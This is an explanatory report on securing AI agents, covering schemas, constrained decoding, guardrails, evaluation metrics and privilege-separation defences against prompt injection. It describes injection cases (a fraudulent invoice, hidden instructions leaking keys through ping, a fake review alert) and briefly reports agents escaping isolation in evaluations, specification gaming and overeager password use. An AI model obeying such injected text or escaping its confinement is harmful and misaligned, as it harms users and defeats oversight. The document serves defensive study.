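# Output constraints, guardrails and evaluation as controls on AI agent behaviour

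## How an AI agent acts and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It receives a task, proposes an action such as sending an email or making a payment, reads the result, and proposes another action until the task is done. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model its tools. The scaffolding matters because the model produces only text. Other software has to send the email or make the payment, and that software can also block the action.

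Developers mostly rely on three kinds of control to keep an agent's actions safe. They constrain the form of the model's output, so that a payment request, for example, always has a recipient and an amount in the right places. They add guardrails, which are checks outside the agent's reasoning that can allow, block or escalate an input, output or action. They also run tests before release (pre-deployment evaluation). People can easily overestimate what each control does. For example, a correctly formatted payment request can still send money to a thief. The protection these controls give also depends on the deployment, meaning a particular installation with its model, tools, permissions, data, users and possible attackers.

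### The loop

Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, *How tool use works*, describes the loop for the most common case, in which the developer's own application runs the tools.

1. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, with a schema for each (a description of the inputs the tool takes).
2. The model generates either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request containing the name of a tool and its arguments.
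3. The application extracts the name and the arguments and runs the operation.
4. The application sends everything so far back to the model, with the result added.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for as long as the model keeps generating tool calls.

Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." But for a few tools, including web search, Anthropic's servers carry out step 3. The result usually exists before the developer's application sees the call, so a check in the developer's own code is usually too late to stop it.

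Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the same loop in symbols. At step t the model f samples an action:

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of all earlier actions and their results, and Mₜ is memory that persists from one session to the next. The action then changes the outside world from state Eₜ₋₁ to state Eₜ and produces an observation:

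(Eₜ, obsₜ) = h(Eₜ₋₁, aₜ)

The action and the observation are added to the record, and the next action depends on both. The "~" sign means that the model samples its action, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs, and one clean run is weak evidence that other runs will be clean.

Much of the security risk comes through obsₜ, because a stranger may have written the web page or email that the tool fetched. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, stresses that a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as a single stream of tokens (the small chunks of text it works in), with no built-in separation between them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which concerns agents that run computing infrastructure, adds two difficulties. The agent picks its tools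 and arguments at run time, so nobody can list its actions in advance. Its memory also persists, so malicious text can still steer it days later.

### An assistant that can send email and move money

A small example from Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes this concrete. An assistant acts for a user through two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`, under three policies:

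- P1: never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.
- P2: never let the day's transfers to any one recipient add up to more than a cap c.
- P3: after the user revokes access, send nothing further.

The policies differ a good deal in what it takes to check them. For P2, a program keeps a running total per recipient per day, and before a transfer of amount v it tests whether the total plus v is at most the cap c. With a cap of 500 dollars, eight transfers of 60 dollars to the same person on the same day go through and the ninth fails, although each is harmless on its own. The date has to come from a clock the agent cannot alter, because if the agent supplied the date, a transfer marked with tomorrow's date could evade the cap.

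Checking P3 requires only one stored fact, whether the user has revoked access. P1 is harder to check because only half of it is a lookup in a list. The other half requires deciding whether a text contains personal data, which depends on what the text means. "The tenant in 4B has started chemotherapy" contains no name or account number, yet most people would call it personal. Ray treats the second half of P1 as something only a fallible judge can decide, and in practice the judge is usually another trained model.

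### Where a control can act

Suppose an email arrives that tells the assistant to forward the client list to a stranger.

Before that day, a tester could have planted similar emails in a copy of the assistant's environment and counted how often the assistant obeyed them. A developer can use the count to decide whether to retrain the model, remove a tool or delay the release, but the test does not block any actions once the assistant is running.

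A filter on input could catch the email before it enters the context. *SafeHarness* (2026), a research design with defences at successive stages of the loop, filters outside content before the first call to the model and again whenever a tool returns a result. It also tags each piece of content with its origin. The second filter applies to the email, which arrives as a tool result in the middle of the task. *Guardrails and human review*, a guide to OpenAI's agent software, warns that its input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and its output guardrails only for the agent that produces the final answer. A developer who installed only an input guardrail could easily but wrongly believe that it covers the email.

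During generation, constrained decoding can enforce the schema by assigning zero probability to every token that would break it. The call to `send_email` will then have a recipient and a body in the right fields, but this does not check who the recipient is.

The next opportunity for a check comes after the model proposes the call and before the application runs it. The exact action, including its recipient and text, can be inspected at this point. A rule-based gate, a model-based guardrail or a person can do the check. A rule-based gate applies fixed, written rules to the proposed action and to trusted facts. A model-based guardrail relies on a trained model's verdict, which can be wrong. In OpenAI's software, a call that needs approval pauses the run, and the application resumes from the saved state once someone approves or rejects the call. People can also make mistakes, and may approve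 a request they have not understood.

The last control is the permissions of the agent's tools. If the mail account has no access to the client list, the assistant cannot forward it, even if every earlier check has failed. Security engineers call this least privilege, meaning that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. The principle is old and sound, but it is harder to apply to agents. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that a developer can settle a phone app's permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things, whereas an agent's task arrives in ordinary language and can change along the way. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found broad agreement among respondents to the US notice that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting.

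Any check on actions also depends on complete mediation, meaning that every consequential action passes through it. If the assistant also has a web browser, it can open the user's webmail and send the message from there, bypassing the gate on `send_email`. A check can also allow a dangerous action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but let the network command `ping` run without it. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` performs.

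### Why an agent does something unsafe

Often the cause is honest error, where the agent gets the user's task wrong without any attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* cites a case from the company's incident log in which a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The email assistant might similarly pay the wrong Ana. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes leaks in which a model sends a connected service more data than the user expected, even though there is no attacker. Anthropic separates plain mistakes from "overeager" behaviour, where the agent understands the goal but takes steps the user would not have approved, such as using a password it happened to find. Both count as error here because the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, though overeager behaviour is a borderline case.

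Prompt injection is different because it is deliberate. Someone places text in material the agent will read, in the hope that it will follow their instructions instead of the user's. An invoice might contain the line "our bank details have changed, please pay the balance to this account". Suppliers do change banks, so the wording alone does not show whether this is an attack. Siu and colleagues therefore define an indirect prompt injection as a case where the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. On this view, whether an action is secure depends on its context, which includes who gave the instruction, what the user asked for and who may see which data. A filter that checks only the wording will either block genuine invoices or let fraudulent ones through.

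A model may also pursue something its user did not ask for. NIST mentions specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose, and misaligned objectives more generally. It lists backdoors, hidden behaviours that someone builds into a model on purpose, as a separate risk. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it wrote that it did not currently see misaligned goals in practice, though it evaluates every model for them. Whatever the reason, agents can work against their confinement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

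A gate can check an action without identifying its cause. For example, it can stop a transfer over the cap whether the transfer results from an honest mistake, an attack or a misaligned model. The cause does matter when measuring how well a guardrail works, because an attacker will look for its weak spots and a misaligned model might. A guardrail that catches nearly all honest mistakes may therefore do much worse against deliberate attempts to get past it.

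### Counting mistakes

The miss rate is the share of forbidden actions that a guardrail lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of permitted actions that it stops. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 actions in a month, of which 20 break a policy and 980 do not. The guardrail stops 18 of the 20, so its miss rate is 2/20, or 10%. It also stops 49 of the 980, a false-block rate of 5%.

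Suppose a guardrail checks 1,000 agent actions, 20 of which should be blocked. It blocks 18 of those 20, a miss rate of 10%, and also blocks 49 of the 980 acceptable actions, a false-alarm rate of 5%. Nearly three quarters of the 67 actions the user sees blocked were therefore acceptable. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether the guardrail is useful, because it is right about 94.9% of the actions, while one that never blocked anything would be right about 98%. Neither the miss rate nor the false-alarm rate means much without the other, since a guardrail that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Many model-based guardrails produce a score and block actions above a threshold, so the developer can lower one rate by accepting a higher value of the other.

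The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Suppose a tester sends the assistant 200 emails with hidden instructions. Without a guardrail, the assistant makes the attacker's transfer in 60 cases, a rate of 30%. With a guardrail that misses 10% of those transfers, 6 get through, a rate of 3%. The 3% attack success rate is lower than the guardrail's 10% miss rate because it also counts the 140 emails that the model ignored without the guardrail.

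*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used benchmark for such attacks. An agent carries out everyday tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank), and some of the data it reads contains planted instructions. A fixed program then inspects the simulated accounts to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The first version combined 97 user tasks with attackers' goals into 629 test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number at over 900. *AgentDyn* (2026) objects that most of the tasks are simple, with three steps on average.

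How much an attack success rate reveals about an agent's security depends on the attacks used to measure it. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that many defences that had looked strong fail more often against injections tuned to the particular agent and defence than against fixed test strings.

### What a claim of security contains

The claim "the assistant is secure" is too vague to be true or false. Makers of conventional software have long had to be more exact, at least when they seek certification. Under the Common Criteria (2017), an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, the developer writes a security target. atsec's *Developer intro to CC* (2024), slides from an evaluation laboratory, explains that this document states which threats the product can counter, which configuration the evaluation covers, and what is assumed about the environment. The evaluators examine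 the product but not the environment, which they assume to be "100% correct". A certified firewall can therefore still protect nothing if an office sets it up badly.

A comparable claim for the email assistant has to specify what is protected (the user's money, the clients' personal data) and from whom. An outsider who can only send mail to the inbox is a much weaker opponent than one who can edit the approved list, and the number of attempts also matters. The claim has to list the tools and accounts the assistant can use, and the actions it rules out. It also needs a period of validity, because a new model version or an extra tool changes the tested system. Under OpenAI's guide, developers whose agents do authorised security testing should check similar things for each action: the target, the action itself, its arguments, the identity behind the call and the agreed time window.

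The full claim might read: "While the model, the tools and the policy settings stay as they are today, nobody who can only send email to this inbox can make the assistant transfer more than 500 dollars a day to any one recipient." A correct gate for P2 could support this claim if every transfer passes through it. But the cap applies per recipient, so a thief with a hundred accounts could take 50,000 dollars in a day without breaking the policy. *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that limits what each agent is authorised to do, also cannot make up for a policy that permits too much. Whether a written policy captures what the user wanted is still an open research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

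## Schemas that force valid tool calls: OpenAI's and Anthropic's strict modes

An application can make a transfer only if it can read the model's request. These requests are usually written in JSON, which pairs field names with values, as in `{"to": "landlord", "amount": 60}`. A model that writes JSON freely will sometimes leave out a field or fill one with the wrong kind of value. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking system needs the number 2 and the model writes "two". Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a setting, `strict: true`, that prevents these errors by restricting which tokens the model can generate. The setting makes agents more reliable, but it does much less to stop harmful actions.

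### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model samples one. Nothing in this process rules out a token that breaks the format. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes constrained decoding, which filters out such tokens just before sampling.

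1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are valid.
2. The model computes probabilities for the next token as usual.
3. The software works out which tokens the grammar allows after the text so far.
4. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which engineers call masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
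5. It samples a token, then repeats steps 2 to 4 until the object is complete.

Step 3 runs again after every token because the set of valid tokens changes. If a schema has one field, `value`, an opening brace is valid at the start but not after the model has written `{"val`. Step 1 is the slow part. In 2024 it took up to ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one the first time the schema was used, so OpenAI stored the result for later requests.

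Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula for steps 3 and 4. In slightly simplified notation, let h be everything the model has read and written so far, and V(h) the set of tokens the grammar allows next. Then

P_C(s | h) = P(s | h) · 1[s ∈ V(h)] / Z(h)

Z(h) = Σ P(s′ | h), summed over all s′ in V(h)

The term 1[s ∈ V(h)] equals 1 if token s is allowed and 0 otherwise. Z(h) is the total probability the model gave to allowed tokens before masking.

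Suppose the email assistant has read an invoice with a fraudulent change of bank details, and has written `{"to": "`. The schema allows three payees. The probabilities below are invented, and each name counts as one token to keep the arithmetic short.

| Next token | Model's probability | Allowed | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| the new account number | 0.70 | no | 0 |
| `landlord` | 0.15 | yes | 0.15 / 0.30 = 0.50 |
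| `ana_lopez` | 0.12 | yes | 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.40 |
| `power_co` | 0.03 | yes | 0.03 / 0.30 = 0.10 |

Here Z is 0.30. The mask usefully keeps the money out of the new account, but it also raises the landlord's chance of receiving a payment from 15% to 50%, and the landlord may be owed nothing. The three payees keep their relative odds because the mask contains no information about which of them is right. The grammar also requires the model to name a payee.

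Constrained decoding, which masks invalid tokens at each step, can produce a different mix of calls than letting the model write freely and discarding invalid answers. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin call A or call B, and would then finish A validly 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. If invalid answers were discarded, nine out of ten remaining answers would be B. Constrained decoding would still begin A or B with equal probability but then force a valid ending, so only half the answers would be B. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) cites several methods for correcting this distortion.

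Software can enforce a schema with a finite-state machine or with a context-free grammar. A finite-state machine cannot match brackets that may be nested to any depth, because it would need a new state for each level and has only a fixed number of states and no other memory. The rules of a context-free grammar can refer to themselves, and a program following them can keep a list of the brackets it still has to close. OpenAI chose context-free grammars for this reason, giving the example of a web page whose elements contain further elements of the same kind. The `transfer` tool has two fields and no nesting, so either method would work. Anthropic also compiles schemas into a grammar, but its *Structured outputs* lists self-referring schemas as unsupported.

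When OpenAI launched the feature in August 2024, training alone enabled its newest GPT-4o model to match the required schema in 93% of cases on the company's own test of complex schemas. Constrained decoding raised this to 100%. An older GPT-4 model had scored under 40%. The test measured only whether the output fitted the schema, and OpenAI warned in the same announcement that the values could still be wrong.

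### A schema for the transfer tool

A strict definition of the transfer tool might look like this in Anthropic's format:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer",
  "description": "Send money from the user's account to an approved payee.",
  "strict": true,
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["landlord", "ana_lopez", "power_co"]
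      },
      "amount": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Whole US dollars, from 1 to 500."
      }
    },
    "required": ["to", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `name` and the two `description` lines describe the tool's purpose to the model. The grammar does not enforce the descriptions, so the model can still output a value outside the range "from 1 to 500".

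The `strict` line turns on constrained decoding, and the effect of leaving it out depends on the interface. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the newer Responses interface tries to convert a schema to strict form when the developer has not set the option. If the conversion fails, the interface falls back to best-effort generation and returns `strict: false`. The older Chat Completions interface is non-strict unless the developer asks for strictness. A developer who leaves the option unset may therefore not get the guarantee.

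The strongest protection in the schema is the `enum` in the `to` field, which lists the permitted values. As long as trusted code writes that list, no email can make the model produce a payee outside it. But if the agent has another tool for adding payees, an attacker can get it to add a new payee first and then pay them. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* allows 1,000 listed values in a schema, which a large company's suppliers could exceed. Anthropic stores compiled schemas for up to 24 hours with weaker protection than it gives to messages, and tells developers to keep health information out of them. A clinic that refunds patients would have to list codes instead of names if the names reveal who its patients are.

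OpenAI also advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. If the user has opened the landlord's page and pressed "pay", the application can set the recipient itself and drop the `to` field, so the model cannot choose who gets the money.

The `amount` field must hold an integer, which rules out "sixty" and "60" in quotation marks. The schema does not fix the unit, so a model that works in cents will write 6000 for sixty dollars, and the grammar will accept it. A limit on the number would help. OpenAI's grammar enforces `minimum` and `maximum`, except on fine-tuned models, but Anthropic's service rejects a schema that contains them. Anthropic's software libraries include helpers that remove the limit from the schema, copy it into the field's description, and in some cases check the model's response against it afterwards. With Claude, code has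 to enforce the 500-dollar limit after the model has produced the call.

A partial workaround for this is to list the permitted values. Anthropic's flight search example lists each permitted number of passengers, from 1 to 10, and a payment tool could likewise offer a few fixed amounts.

The last two lines of the schema require both fields and forbid any others. The ban on extra fields matters if the payment software behind the tool would act on something like `"override_cap": true`. Requiring a field can also lead the model to fill in a value the user never gave. If the user writes "pay Ana back" without a sum, the model can ask how much, but once it starts a call, the grammar requires an integer and the model will supply one. OpenAI warns that a model may invent values when the input does not fit the schema.

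A schema gives less protection to `send_email`. Both companies' strict modes can require that the recipient be a well-formed email address, but an attacker's address is also well formed. The body is free text, so the schema would allow the sentence about the tenant's chemotherapy.

### Exceptions and limits

Both companies list cases in which the output may not match the schema. If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal replaces the structured output. If the response reaches its maximum length, it stops partway through. The second case is more dangerous for a payment. If the model is writing an amount of 600 and the output ends at `"amount": 60`, a standard JSON parser will reject the unfinished object, but a program that repairs broken JSON by adding the missing brace would pay 60 dollars.

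Anthropic names another exception, in which the model may return a value from a fixed list with different capitalisation, without an error. The change is typically in the first letter of a word that follows a space, so a schema that permits "Conversation topic 3" can yield "Conversation Topic 3". Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values and avoiding lists in which two values differ only in case. Short lower-case codes without spaces, such as `power_co`, make the problem less likely. OpenAI tells developers in its guide that they need not worry about invalid values from a fixed list.

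| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Strict tools per request | 20 at most | no fixed number; advice to start with fewer than 20 tools |
| Optional fields | 24 at most | none, but a field may accept "null" |
| Fields that accept several types | 16 at most | no separate limit |
| Other limits on size | 180 seconds to compile | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting |
| Sign of a refusal | stop reason `refusal` | separate `refusal` field |
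| Sign of a cut-off | stop reason `max_tokens` | finish reason `length` |

Anthropic sets its limits because complex schemas produce very large grammars. Each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, and fields with several possible types make it especially large. An agent with 40 tools can make only 20 of them strict in a request, and Anthropic suggests saving strict mode for tools where a malformed call would do real harm. OpenAI gives its figure of 20 for a different reason, saying that models choose more accurately among fewer tools.

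Some tools, including Anthropic's toolsets for operating a computer and a web browser, don't accept strict mode. An agent could use these same toolsets to bypass a check on `send_email`. At OpenAI, strict mode switches off when a fine-tuned model makes several calls in one turn. In 2024, this happened with all models.

### Valid calls that are still wrong

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much a schema adds to correctness by running small open models on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a standard test in which a model must turn a request into a function call. A program compares the call's function name and arguments with the expected ones, without running the function. Each model answered 40 items per category in each of five runs, first without an enforced schema and then with one.

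| Model | Valid form, free | Valid form, schema | Correct call, free | Correct call, schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.575 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.545 |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time, and the schema changed nothing for them. Qwen gained 0.155 in validity but only 0.055 in accuracy. Verma thinks the gain probably came from calls that had been right in substance but unreadable, though the published totals do not show what happened to individual items. With the schema on, every call from all three models was valid, but more than 40% were wrong. The models are small and two of them date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current commercial models. The gap between validity and accuracy is a more general finding, because a schema does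 not pick the right function.

Sometimes an agent should not call any tool. BFCL tests this with requests that none of the available functions fits. Qwen made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama in 79.0% and Mistral in 46.0%, although Llama and Mistral had almost the same accuracy on ordinary calls. For an assistant that can move money, an unnecessary call may be worse than a missing one.

Lee tested whether constrained decoding itself makes models worse at holding back. The models were three versions of Qwen3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Lee drew 200 queries from the benchmark MetaTool, each of which comes in two versions. One version offers ten tools that include a suitable one, and the other offers ten unsuitable tools. The prompt tells the model to answer "None" if nothing fits. The models worked through every item in English and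 in Korean, five times over, under three conditions:

- free generation, with up to 256 tokens for an answer and an explanation;
- free generation that stops at the end of the first line;
- a one-line answer from a grammar that allows only the ten tool names and "None".

The third condition differs from the first in two ways, the grammar and the shorter answer. The middle condition is included to separate their effects. The table shows the difference between the third condition and the first in percentage points.

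| Model and language | Declining when no tool fits | Choosing the right tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | +1.5 | +62.7 |

In the worst case, the share of correct refusals to call a tool fell from 65.0% to 35.5%. Four of the six changes in this measure are statistically clear, and all four are declines. The other two, −0.5 and +1.5 points, could be chance. The models chose the right tool more often in every case, so the constraint made them more likely to name a tool. Averaged over items that needed a tool and items that didn't, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, but whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong call does.

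The near-zero result for the smallest model in Korean combines two large, opposite effects. Stopping after one line lowered accuracy at declining by 20.0 points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5. Across the study, Lee found that 545 of the 698 wrong responses that became correct refusals with the grammar had previously contained no readable answer. The grammar mostly made output readable, and Lee found no sign that it improved the decision.

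These results apply only partly to strict mode. Lee's grammar covered the whole answer, whereas OpenAI's default setting lets the model reply in ordinary text instead of calling a tool. If a developer sets `tool_choice` to "required", however, the model must make at least one call, so it can decline only if one of the tools does nothing. Lee also cites Li and colleagues (2026), who found the opposite failure. Applying a schema to the answer stopped open models from calling tools at all, because the grammar excluded the bracket that opens a call.

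### The dispute over reasoning

Researchers disagree about whether constrained decoding makes models reason worse. Tam and colleagues started the argument in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which showed lower accuracy when models had to reason inside a JSON structure. A fair comparison is hard because asking for JSON changes the prompt and often the length of the answer, as well as the decoding.

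Some later evidence still suggests that constrained decoding itself harms accuracy. Verma gave three models 200 school mathematics problems and measured the effects of asking for JSON and enforcing it separately. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by a few points in either direction, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b (a noisier figure) and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Such tests can easily mislead. In Verma's first attempt, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because its long reasoning hit the length limit before it reached an answer. With that reasoning mode off, it scored 90.9%.

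In *The Constraint Tax*, Jaideep Ray (2026) found that enforcing a JSON structure during decoding greatly reduced accuracy in a task close to tool use. A 1.5-billion-parameter model had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When the prompt merely asked for JSON, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. When the decoder enforced the same structure, every entry was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Of the 104 incorrect entries, 102 were wrong only in the duration, such as a 30-minute meeting entered as 180 minutes, which a calendar would accept without detecting the error. In a wider set of tasks, two of three small models lost accuracy under enforcement, and the third gained because its unconstrained output had often been malformed.

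Other researchers attribute most of the drop in performance to the prompt. Ivan Yee Lee and two colleagues, in a study summarised by Janghoon Lee, found that asking for a format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average and enforcing it lowered them by a further 1.6. They warned against applying this result to tool calls, where a constraint limits which answers are possible as well as how they are written.

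Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that enforcement helps when the comparison is fair. Their proof is short. Fix the prompt and the model's reasoning, and let Y* be the correct answer, written as one particular sequence of tokens. If the grammar allows Y*, masking changes its probability to

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / Z*

where Z* is the product of the Z values at each step on the way to Y*. No Z is greater than 1, so the probability of the correct answer cannot fall. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.60 and Z* is 0.90, the constraint raises it to about 0.67.

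The tests covered eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using mathematics problems and a puzzle that involves joining the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and required format, constrained decoding generally matched or beat unconstrained decoding. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from constraints that carried information about the answer, such as that it must have exactly four letters. Forcing a model to begin with a set phrase for reasoning had mixed results, and in one case reduced performance by 6.6%.

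The proof holds under its assumptions, but two of them limit how far it applies to agents. The first is that the reasoning is fixed, so the proof does not cover a model that has to reason inside the constrained text, where the mask can change the reasoning too. Nguyen and colleagues accept that the mask can help or hurt in that case. The second is that only one sequence of tokens is correct. Their scoring also counts a right answer in the wrong format as an error, so part of the measured benefit comes from more answers being readable.

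The second assumption may explain how Janghoon Lee could find a loss even though "None" was always an allowed answer. Suppose no tool fits, and the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "The", which would begin the sentence "The answer is None", 0.15 to "None" and 0.25 to `weather`. A reader would count either way of declining as correct, for a total of 0.75. The grammar forbids "The", so "None" rises to 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 and `weather` to 0.625. The probability of declining has fallen from 0.75 to 0.375, even though "None" itself has become more likely, as the proof requires. These numbers are invented, but Lee's data fit the pattern. The loss depended on how much probability the grammar removed at the first token, and it grew steeply only once that share passed about 0.48.

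The two camps are thus measuring partly different things, but Verma's 25-point loss for Llama also came from a comparison in which both prompts asked for JSON. Differences in models, schemas and decoding software could explain the conflict, but nobody has yet run both designs on the same setup. Both camps report good results from letting the model reason freely first and constraining only the final output. Jaideep Ray kept the full 91.5% on the calendar task by converting the model's unconstrained answer into the required form afterwards. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI suggested putting a separate field for reasoning steps inside the schema. Anthropic now warns that such a field may trigger a refusal, and directs developers to the model's separate thinking output.

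### What the guarantee covers

If a strict call is complete and the model has not refused, the call names a tool that exists, includes the required fields, and gives each one a value of the right type or from the allowed list, apart from Anthropic's exception for capital letters. This is enough to keep a program from crashing on bad input. Narrow fields can also leave an attacker little room to pass instructions through them. Strict mode does not establish whether anyone with authority asked for the action, whether the values are true, or whether the action is still permitted.

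The call `{"to": "landlord", "amount": 450}` looks the same whether the request came from the user or from a stranger's email. The fixed list of recipients limits where the money can go, but a dishonest landlord is on the list. A check can't tell these cases apart without the source of the instruction, and the call has no field for that. Adding one would not help if the model fills it in, because the same email could include instructions for what to write there.

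The schema cannot check whether 450 is the rent the user owes. If the list contains two people named Ana, the schema accepts either one. A date field guarantees a real calendar date but not today's date, so the daily cap on transfers needs a clock outside the agent's control.

Timing remains a problem even if every value is correct. Shawn Ray defines a policy as a set of permitted sequences of actions, but a schema checks only one call at a time, so it cannot enforce the daily cap on its own. The application could lower the schema's maximum after each payment to what remains of the day's allowance, but it would then be keeping the running total itself. This fails if the model makes two calls in one turn, because both are checked against the same maximum, though OpenAI has a setting that limits the model to one call per turn. If access is revoked, the application can remove `transfer` from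 the next request, but a call the model has already generated is still valid, and only a check at execution can stop it.

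## Passing only numbers and fixed choices: a Berkeley defence against prompt injection

Strict mode checks the call an agent makes, but by then a malicious email may already have shaped the decision behind it. A schema improves security more if the developer puts it earlier, between the untrusted text and the model that decides what to do. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three agents this way in *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, a project led from the University of California, Berkeley. In each agent, one model reads the untrusted text but cannot act on it. It can pass only numbers and fixed choices to a second model, which acts but never sees the text. They call this method type-directed privilege separation. No attack succeeded in their tests. Two of the agents worked as well as before, and the third lost most of its ability.

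### The Dual LLM pattern

The division into two models comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. A privileged model takes the user's request and has the tools. A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and anything else a stranger may have written, and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, carries values between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

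1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model writes a reply that contains the name `$VAR2`, and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen.

The privileged model receives only the two names. Values that it can move but not read are called opaque variables. If the email contains an order to delete the inbox, the order reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot delete anything.

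The pattern's weakness is that the privileged model cannot react to what the email says. It can't accept a meeting if it never learns the proposed time. Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that sorts text into fixed categories, because software can check that the answer is one of them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025), a catalogue of safer designs, includes a similar design that Willison has also described. A separate sub-agent reads each file and answers only yes or no when asked whether the file contains one of this month's invoices.

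Jacob and colleagues make this exception the main way for the quarantined agent to pass information to the privileged agent. They permit four types of value: integers, decimal numbers, booleans (true or false) and a choice from a developer-written list. A record may combine several such fields. Free text must stay in opaque variables. The privileged agent can send anything to the quarantined agent, because the quarantined agent can do no harm with it. They describe the Dual LLM pattern as letting no information through, which overlooks Willison's exception and makes their idea sound newer than it is. They add measurements on working agents and a wider set of types.

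Even an attacker who completely controls the quarantined agent cannot send a sentence to the privileged agent, so the security argument does not depend on the quarantined agent resisting attack. A detector of malicious text, in contrast, has to recognise each new wording.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends the Dual LLM pattern in another direction. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the flaw in that pattern that CaMeL addresses. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address, so an injection in the notes can replace it with the attacker's. In CaMeL, the privileged model first writes the whole plan as a short program. A special interpreter runs the program and attaches to each value a record of its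 sources and permitted readers, which *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes as its "capabilities". A policy can then stop an email whose recipient came from an untrusted file, or ask the user. Because the privileged model writes the program before any model reads the notes, CaMeL copes badly with tasks in which the next step depends on the content. Jacob and colleagues let typed values influence each decision and never ask the user, but a developer has to design the fields for each application.

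### Three agents

The shopping agent searches a simulated store, WebShop, for a product that fits the user's request, and buys it. Anyone can write a review, so the quarantined agent reads each one and returns two integers, which rate how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The privileged agent works with the median of each score and the number of reviews. In the attack, a competitor adds a fake safety alert to one review of the right product, claiming that the product is illegal and the agent must leave the page. The test used 500 shopping requests with five trials each, and a result counted if it occurred in at least three trials.

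The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined agent reads the thread and returns a list of proposed times, each chosen from fixed one-hour slots. It also writes a description of the meeting, which may include a video link, and this description goes into an opaque variable. The privileged agent compares the times with the user's calendar, and a third model writes the reply from the user's instructions and the times to offer. Jacob and colleagues generated 200 calendars and paired them into 100 negotiations. In the attack, the other party asked for the user's entire calendar. Every event description contained a secret code, and the attack succeeded if the code appeared in an outgoing email.

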